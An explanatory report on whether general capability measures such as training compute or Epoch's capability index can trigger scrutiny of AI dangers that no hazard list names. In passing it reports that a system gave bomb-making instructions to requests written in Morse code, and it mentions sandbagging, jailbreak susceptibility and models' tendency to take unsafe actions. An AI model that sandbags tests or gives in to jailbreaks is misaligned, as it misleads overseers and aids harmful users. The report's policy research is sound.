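# General Capability Measures as Triggers for Unlisted AI Risks

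## Lists of named dangers and the case for a general trigger

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities before release. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some governments have written laws with a similar aim. Most of these frameworks and laws use a hazard list, which names dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks and gives each its own tests and thresholds. Some also use a measure of a model's overall capability, so that a strong enough model gets scrutiny even if nobody has named the danger it poses. AI policy writers disagree over whether such a measure works for this purpose, and over whether a rule should target a harm that its drafters cannot describe.

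### How a hazard list works

An entry on a hazard list has four parts: a named danger, a threshold (the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious), a test for whether a model has reached that level, and safeguards for models that have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three entries, covering biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company lists only dangers that could cause severe harm, by which it means killing or badly injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

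The cybersecurity entry came into use in 2026. Its higher threshold, "Critical", applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach this level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. In response, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release,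 trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a comparable table, whose entries include chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings. Lists like these are useful because each test and safeguard is designed for a specific harm, so an outsider can ask whether the developer ran the right test and read the result correctly.

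OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangers to list, and a danger that nobody has thought of fails two of them. The danger must be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm, and "measurable", meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that do not yet qualify, but it too contains only dangers that someone has named. They include nuclear and radiological threats and "sandbagging", where a model performs differently under test than in real use.

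An unlisted danger is a serious harm that the current hazard list does not describe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the framework with these five criteria and gave it 0% for identifying unknown risks. The graders found no procedure for discovering new kinds of risk before deployment. The framework did provide for expert red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, but only after a model had passed a threshold already on the list, and finding new risks was not a stated purpose.

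Tests can miss even a listed danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw people found only after the system's release. Bomb-making was a known danger, but the testers had missed this way of getting the instructions. According to the same document, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and people often discover unexpected abilities after deployment.

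### What a general trigger adds

A trigger is a level of some measure that, once crossed, creates a duty such as testing, reporting or delay. Each threshold on a hazard list is a trigger for one danger. A catch-all trigger is intended to cover unlisted dangers too, and it uses a capability proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a model's overall capability.

Three proxies dominate the discussion:

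- Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the European Union's AI Act, for example, draws a line at 10²⁵ of them.
- The task horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.
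- AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, fully or in large part, and Anthropic's policy includes a threshold of this type.

Any trigger can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones, while raising it does the reverse.

### The argument in four links

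The case for a catch-all trigger depends on four claims: unlisted dangers tend to rise with general capability, the proxy tracks that capability, a model crosses the threshold before the danger arrives, and crossing it starts an inquiry that can find the danger. If any one of these is false, a dangerous model can get through, and each failure looks different from outside.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give two reasons to expect unlisted dangers to rise with capability. Many abilities can be used for good or harm, so improving them for one use improves them for the other. People also use stronger models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure can do more harm. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Any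 general capability threshold would miss such a system, however well chosen the proxy. Risk also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use AI, and how well society copes with attacks and failures.

Even if danger follows capability, a trigger can fail because the number it uses no longer measures capability. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of Aya 23 8B, a language model that easily outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Parameter count is only one ingredient of training compute, but the example illustrates the concern that a trigger based on the wrong number flags a large, mediocre model and misses a small, strong one.

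A proxy could rank every model correctly and still fail if its threshold is set so high that harm occurs before any model reaches it. Setting the threshold well requires some idea of which abilities appear at which level, and Hooker argues that the record of such predictions is poor. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capabilities can jump, or seem to jump, while the underlying training measure improves smoothly. Hooker also points out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more rare items from their training data, which can leak private information. These harms grow with scale but appear far below the legal thresholds, so the thresholds come much too late for them. Training compute does have a timing advantage over test scores, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a test requires an existing model.

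The last claim, about the inquiry, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model crosses the threshold early enough, but its developer responds only by running the tests on the hazard list. Those tests look for listed dangers, so the developer can get clean results while an unlisted danger goes undetected. A general trigger works as a catch-all only if crossing it starts a search that goes beyond the list.

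All four claims must hold for the trigger to lead someone to the danger, so their probabilities multiply. If each claim has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold (an invented figure), the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That is lower than the chance for any single claim, but still much higher than the chance of finding the danger by luck while testing for something else, which is all that a hazard list alone offers.

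### Who makes the argument

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues make the case for a general trigger most explicitly in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on what they call a "Compute Pause Button". They contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can quantify risk from historical data and known modes of failure. Advanced AI has no such record, they argue, and its failures may be unpredictable in principle, so tests for dangerous capabilities "fail to address unknown failure modes". They propose training compute as an indirect but practical proxy for risk because it is objective, already familiar from existing policy, and available early enough to act on.

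Above their trigger threshold, the proposed regime would halt the training run by controlling access to chips. The chain of argument then no longer needs an inquiry that can find the danger, because the model would not be built. However, every false alarm would also stop a model from being built, which is a serious consequence to base on an indirect proxy. Readers who doubt any of the first three links therefore have more reason to resist a halt than a reporting duty. One of the authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier development.

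Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that any fixed compute threshold will become outdated, since better algorithms will let developers get the same result with less compute. They propose using a broad set of capability tests to show when a model has matched earlier performance with less compute, so that an expert panel can then adjust the threshold. They think this avoids their own objection to testing, because the tests would only have to measure general progress, not pinpoint any particular danger. They would also add a substantial safety margin until the science of testing improves.

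*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends a much lighter rule. Compute determines which models are tested for dangerous capabilities, and only the test results can lead to restrictions. The argument is largely about cost. Without some filter, a government trying to catch dangerous models would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk, and startups would suffer most. A compute threshold that rises over time limits the requirement to a few rich developers.

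This kind of argument supports something narrower than the catch-all triggers it is sometimes used to defend. The essay is about "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that models lack today and may soon acquire, and its examples are all dangers that already have names: bioweapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The trigger determines which models are tested, but the tests come from a list. If a model posed a danger that nobody had anticipated, the two-stage system would correctly select it for testing but then test it only for other dangers.

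Heim and Koessler make a weaker claim about compute than Al Ramiah and colleagues do, and they defend it more carefully. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an "initial filter". They think such a proxy can justify light and provisional demands, such as notifying a regulator or running evaluations, but that burdensome and definitive demands should wait for better evidence. They would allow some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, so long as the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

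Other fields have filters like this. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site in depth only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform rule is the closer parallel, because it selects companies whose mistakes would affect many people, without specifying the harm. The contaminant rule is nearer to a hazard list, because it starts from a substance that somebody already suspects.

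### The case for naming the harm

Hooker's essay best states the opposing view. When it appeared in July 2024, no deployed model met the US government's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only a handful would meet the EU's. Hooker infers that governments set the thresholds because they believed future levels of compute would bring unforeseen risks, and objects that none had justified the number it chose. Hooker argues that a government should say which risks a threshold is meant to reduce. Otherwise nobody can judge how likely it is to work, and citizens cannot tell whether scarce technical staff are working on the right risks while models already in use do harm.

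Hooker would replace a single compute threshold with an index of several measures that can change over time. For biological risk, the index should include specialised biology benchmarks. Hooker would also let it include a measure of general performance, so the proposal leaves more room for general measures than its criticism of compute might suggest. Heim and Koessler reply that the essay neglects what compute thresholds can reasonably do, which is to select models for a closer look.

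That reply addresses the crudeness of compute but not the demand for a named harm. By definition, nobody can fully meet that demand for an unlisted danger. A government could meet part of it by stating how severe a harm it has in mind without describing how the harm would come about, much as OpenAI does with its figures for deaths and economic damage. Hooker doubts that researchers can foresee which abilities will emerge at which scale. If they cannot, they cannot be confident that a compute threshold is in the right place or that their list of dangers is complete.

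A broader objection is that governments should regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. Perault argues that existing law already covers most harmful conduct and that rules about how developers build models mainly hurt startups. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that has an interest in the answer because it invests in technology companies. The argument is sound for fraud or discrimination, where a court can identify the wrongdoer and order compensation for the victim. It is weaker for the catastrophic harms that safety frameworks cover, because punishment comes only after the harm and there may be nobody left who can pay for the damage.

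The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticizes both rules on use and rules on models. Rules on use can burden developers as much as rules on models do, and often more, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting the technology. Models are a poor target because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so a trigger based on one model at a time may measure only a component of the system.

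### A worked example with 100 models

Hooker complains that nobody can tell whether a general threshold works. Counting the misses and false alarms afterwards partly answers this complaint, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

In a hypothetical example, developers release 100 models in a year. Six pose a danger on the hazard list, four pose an unlisted danger, and the other 90 are harmless. Every model is tested for the listed dangers. The tests flag five of the six models that pose a listed danger and wrongly flag three harmless ones. They flag none of the four that pose an unlisted danger.

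Now the regulator adds a general trigger, which 20 models cross. Three of these pose an unlisted danger. Five pose a listed danger, including the one the tests had missed. The other 12 are harmless, and the list had already flagged one of them.

| Rule | Models flagged | Dangerous models caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list alone | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| List plus general trigger | 23 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
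| List plus a lower general trigger | 43 | 9 | 1 | 34 |

The general trigger flags four more dangerous models, but also 11 more harmless ones. The last row uses a threshold low enough to flag 20 more models, all of them harmless. The one dangerous model still missed is a narrow system whose general scores fall below even that threshold.

"Caught" here means only that someone examines the model more closely. If the inquiry finds the danger in two of the four extra models and clears the other two, three dangerous models still reach the public. A halt of the kind Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would have prevented all four from being built, along with the 11 harmless models.

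The result depends most on the assumption that three of the four models with an unlisted danger lie above the line. If unlisted dangers were unrelated to general capability, those four models could fall anywhere among the 100. A line that 20 models cross would then catch 0.8 of the four on average, the same as picking 20 models at random.

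## Whether dangerous abilities rise with general capability

In the example of 100 models, the general trigger caught three of the four models with an unlisted danger because those three were also strong overall. The example assumes that unlisted dangers tend to appear in models that are strong overall. Researchers can't test this directly for a danger nobody has described, but they can check whether abilities in general rise together from one model to the next, and whether the abilities behind named dangers rise with them. Both checks require a number for general capability.

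### How a capability index works

A capability index gives each model a single score, which researchers estimate from its results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme). A plain average would be misleading, because developers run different models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark may indicate more capability than 90% on an easy one. Relying on a single benchmark is also a problem, because once strong models pass nearly everything on it, it is saturated and its scores no longer distinguish them.

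Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI. They give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, turns the three numbers into an expected score between 0 and 1:

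expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the other two work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Epoch publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Epoch lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

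For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WeirdML, α × (C − D) is 0.08 × (130 − 145.4), or −1.23, which the curve converts to a score of 23%. The same calculation gives the other cells. The formula predicts these scores, and the models' actual results can differ.

| Model | ECI | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |

The steep benchmark clearly separates models whose ability is near 145, but models far below that all score close to zero. The shallow benchmark separates models less clearly, but over a wider range. According to Epoch, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML.

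In practice the calculation is reversed, and ability is estimated from scores. Suppose a new model scores 40% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone would put its ability at about 140, and the ARC-AGI score alone at about 147. Ho and colleagues use a least-squares fit, which picks the ability that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. With the benchmark values held fixed, that gives about 146.4, which is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI has a steeper curve and so gives a more precise estimate of ability. A model at 146.4 should score about 52% on WeirdML and 55% on ARC-AGI, so this one did 12 points worse than expected on the first and 5 points better on the second.

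Those leftover gaps are called residuals, and the index does not include them. They matter for a catch-all trigger because a narrow strength would show up in them. Two models can have the same index but quite different residuals, so a danger that depends on one unusual skill might be present in only one of them.

The real fit estimates every model and benchmark at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their single number per model accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses a model's release date or training compute, so any link between the index and either of them is an empirical finding.

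The size of a gap on the scale is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) objects that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do in IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This objection matters little for a trigger, which needs only a ranking and a threshold, and more for claims about how far ahead of a trend a model is.

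### How much one factor explains

An index can be useful only if abilities rise and fall together. Researchers usually test this with principal component analysis, which takes a table of models' benchmark scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If this sum, called the first component, accounts for most of the variation in the table, a model's value on it predicts most of that model's scores. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests rise together.

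*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an early study, analysed 77 language models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. The paper also used simple benchmarks and weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in several steps. This supports the first link better than a correlation found afterwards would. However, the prediction relied heavily on programming skill, so the general component alone would have predicted less accurately.

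Newer and harder benchmarks give a lower figure. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variation in scores. Epoch used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing results. All the benchmarks listed for the first component had positive weights of similar size, so it still recognisably measured general ability.

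The second component was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret. High-scoring models were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, and poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch thinks the component reflects Anthropic's focus on coding and agents. Ho and colleagues found traces of the same pattern in their residuals. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench.

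*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds a much stronger common factor, which explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The comparable figure for people is usually 40 to 60%. The paper then splits a slightly different set of models by period, using four benchmarks. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following months, and 64% from September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. The last figure is based on four models, so it is at most weak evidence that abilities are separating.

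Krakauer also subtracts the common factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turn negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. But the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so the remainders sum to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

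The percentages from these analyses are hard to compare, because each depends on the models and tests included. A set of models ranging from tiny to huge will show a larger common factor than a set with similar abilities. Epoch AI produced a simpler summary by ranking models on each of its benchmarks and comparing the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's mathematics results therefore predict its coding results almost as well as they predict its results on other mathematics tests.

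### Named dangers and general capability

None of those benchmarks measures a danger. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety measure anything separate from capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, taken from the first principal component of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

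The researchers scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. In the table, signs are reversed where necessary so that a positive figure means more capable models did worse on safety.

| Unsafe result | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 0.88 |
| Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 0.86 |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 0.81 |
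| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | 0.67 |
| Ethical violations in text-based games | 0.53 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals) | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| Errors in everyday moral judgement | −0.82 |

The three knowledge results come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of questions on hazardous subjects. They are the best early evidence for the first link, and the same scores correlated just as closely with training compute. But an ordinary benchmark in this study would also correlate with the general score at about 0.84, the square root of the 71% of variation that the score explains. Hazardous knowledge therefore tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary exam subject would. This is encouraging for a general trigger if an unlisted danger consists of exam-like knowledge, but it is less informative about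 other dangers. The models also ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and almost any two tests would correlate across so wide a range.

Later work has tested knowledge closer to actual misuse. *FUSE* (2026) contains 3,773 questions on biology and chemistry, of which 3,469 cover general science that a person would need first. Accuracy on a narrower set of 138 questions was lower than on the full collection, by 16.8 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and by 14.8 for Kimi K3, a much newer Chinese model. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific skill overstates a model's knowledge of hazards unless testers separate the two. This gap is consistent with the first link, since a model can know less about hazards than about science in general and still gain on both as it improves. But it means a regulator cannot judge the size of a danger from a general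 score.

How closely persuasion tracks general capability depends on the test. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of measuring how persuasive 15 models are. The models' ranking on a test about matters of opinion had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on general capability. The correlation was −0.04 on a test in which a model tries to get money out of its counterpart, and −0.57 on one about arguing for false claims. The last figure is negative because more capable models refused that task more often. A refusal lowers a model's score without showing that it lacks the ability, and someone who removes or gets around its safety training may get the ability back. So a danger can rise with general capability even when the measured correlation is weak or negative.

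A model's tendency to act unsafely is distinct from its ability to do so. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take unsafe actions in simulated tasks, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It compares the results with each model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on competing models' answers. The correlation between rating and safety was about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest rated models and among the most prone to unsafe actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to them than most models rated above it.

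A general trigger therefore cannot identify which models are inclined to misbehave. It can still be worth having as a safeguard against misbehavior, because a strong model can do more damage than a weak one with the same inclination.

### A jump in one domain

Even a model that is strong overall can be much stronger in some domains than its overall level suggests. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call models "jagged" when they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They want developers to measure and report this unevenness, partly for safety reasons. A trigger based on an average over many benchmarks could miss an isolated strength.

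The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence. It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploit development, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make a program do something it should not.

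For exploit development, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models became visible once newer, harder tests existed. Some observers had earlier concluded that the models were level, partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos and partly because several benchmarks were close to saturation.

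It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding software flaws. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to check their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. In July, its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported further signs that AI was finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, but a higher count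 could result from either a more capable model or more searching.

Mythos Preview's general capability also jumped, so the model is weaker evidence of a split between cyber ability and general capability than it first appears. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend on its own version of the capability index. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead in general capability, compared with seven months in exploit development. The two trends cover different models and benchmarks, and five months is within Epoch's interval of 3 to 13 months. A trigger based on general capability and set near the frontier would have flagged this model.

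The general score could not have shown where the danger lay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities. For known chemical and biological weapons, it reports that the model is more capable than its predecessors but that its profile is "effectively similar" for the purposes of the overall risk assessment. The same general advance thus came with a large change in one listed danger and hardly any in another.

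The general index would not have shown a jump confined to cyber ability. It contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, and Epoch had to add 34 to build the current version of its cyber index. Epoch also scales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A domain index can therefore show a sudden jump, but not whether the domain has been pulling steadily away from general capability for years. For the first link, a steady separation would matter more than a single jump.

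### Specialist models

The gap between dangerous abilities and general capability is largest in models with little general capability. Biological design models, for example, learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can be very good at biology but unable to hold a conversation, write a program or answer an exam question.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A standard approximation, which Ren and colleagues also use, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the units of training data. For Evo 2 that gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

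Evo 2 can estimate whether a change in a human gene is likely to be harmful, and can write new DNA sequences as long as the genomes of simple organisms. ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. These abilities are valuable in medicine and basic research, but the concern is that a user could apply them to toxins or disease-causing organisms. For this reason, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

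A capability index does no better than training compute at catching these models. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. Many would get no ECI, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and most benchmarks cannot be run on a DNA model. Specialised models like these are the narrow systems that *Frontier AI Auditing* raised concerns about, and the only model that the lower trigger still missed in the earlier example was one of them.

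One response is to set a lower compute threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 and ESM3 are well above the lower threshold. However, the drafters could write that rule only because they had already thought of biology. The rule uses compute to test for a hazard already on a list, so it would not catch a specialist model in a field that nobody had considered.

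The gap may matter less if specialist models are dangerous mainly when experts use them. A design model produces sequences, but someone still has to decide what to ask for, judge the output and do the laboratory work. A beginner would need help with all of that, perhaps from a strong general model that operates the specialist one as a tool. A trigger based on the general model's capability could then catch the combination, but it would not catch a skilled group that needs only the design model.

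### Why past correlations may not hold for a new ability

Most of the correlations so far come from models released over several years. Nearly everything about AI models has improved in that time, so even unrelated abilities will appear to rise together. Epoch AI cites the task-horizon measurements, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

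Time trends inflate the common factor in Krakauer's data but don't fully explain it. Release date alone accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the two tests shared nothing but a time trend, their scores would still correlate at √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58. After Krakauer removed the time trend, their scores correlated at 0.47, the weakest correlation among the ten pairs of tests. The average correlation across the ten pairs fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation that one factor explained fell from 90% to 77%.

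Setting a trigger is more like comparing models with the trend removed, because a regulator has to distinguish between models released within months of each other. Knowing that they all outperform GPT-2 doesn't help with that.

The choice of benchmarks can also make scores agree. People build tests for abilities that customers want and that are easy to mark, and developers then train for them. Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. In a separate analysis of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Some abilities lag behind. For example, AI systems struggled to learn from experience on a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in July 2026, based on a complex board game. An unlisted danger has no benchmark, so none of these studies cover it. The studies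 also leave out most specialist models, which removes the cases where the correlation would be weakest.

The reason abilities have risen together matters more than how closely they have tracked each other. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

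In the deep world, an unlisted dangerous ability would rise with a model's other abilities even if nobody trained for it or tested it. In the contingent world, it would rise only if it drew on skills that developers were improving for other reasons. Exploit development does not help decide between the two, because it relies on programming, which every leading developer trains for, and so would rise in both. A dangerous ability far removed from any commercial product would be a better test.

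Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent view. Claudiness suggests that a company can make its models excellent at coding without making them exceptional at advanced mathematics, and developers are spending heavily on specialised training data. But early large language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training on little more than uncurated web text, which fits the deep view better. Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark for an unusual task and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

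Suppose again that there are 100 models, and that the general trigger is set so that the 20 with the highest general capability cross it. If general capability and some dangerous ability both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them determines how many of the four models that rank highest in the dangerous ability the trigger catches on average.

| Correlation between general capability and the dangerous ability | Dangerous models caught, out of 4 |
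|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 |

The earlier example, in which the trigger caught three of the four, assumes a correlation of about 0.65 between the danger and general capability. Hazardous knowledge had a stronger correlation with capability in 2024, at 0.81 to 0.88, and the correlation between a typical pair of Epoch's benchmarks is slightly above 0.65. If a danger followed capability only as loosely as the tendencies in *PropensityBench* do, the trigger would do barely better than picking 20 models at random.

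## Training compute as a trigger

The European Union, California and New York have each written a general trigger into law, and all three use training compute rather than a capability index. Training compute is known before there are any test scores to build an index from. But compute is an input to training, so a trigger based on it works only as long as compute and capability remain correlated.

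### How to count it

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then adjusting its parameters to make the actual token more likely. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token, which is the basis of the approximation used earlier for Evo 2:

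training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold used in California and New York.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. In practice, chips run well below that speed. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on the newer H100 chip, at about 400 trillion operations per second each, which comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 17% more than the formula gives. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical,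 because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, compute grows 17% in about six weeks.

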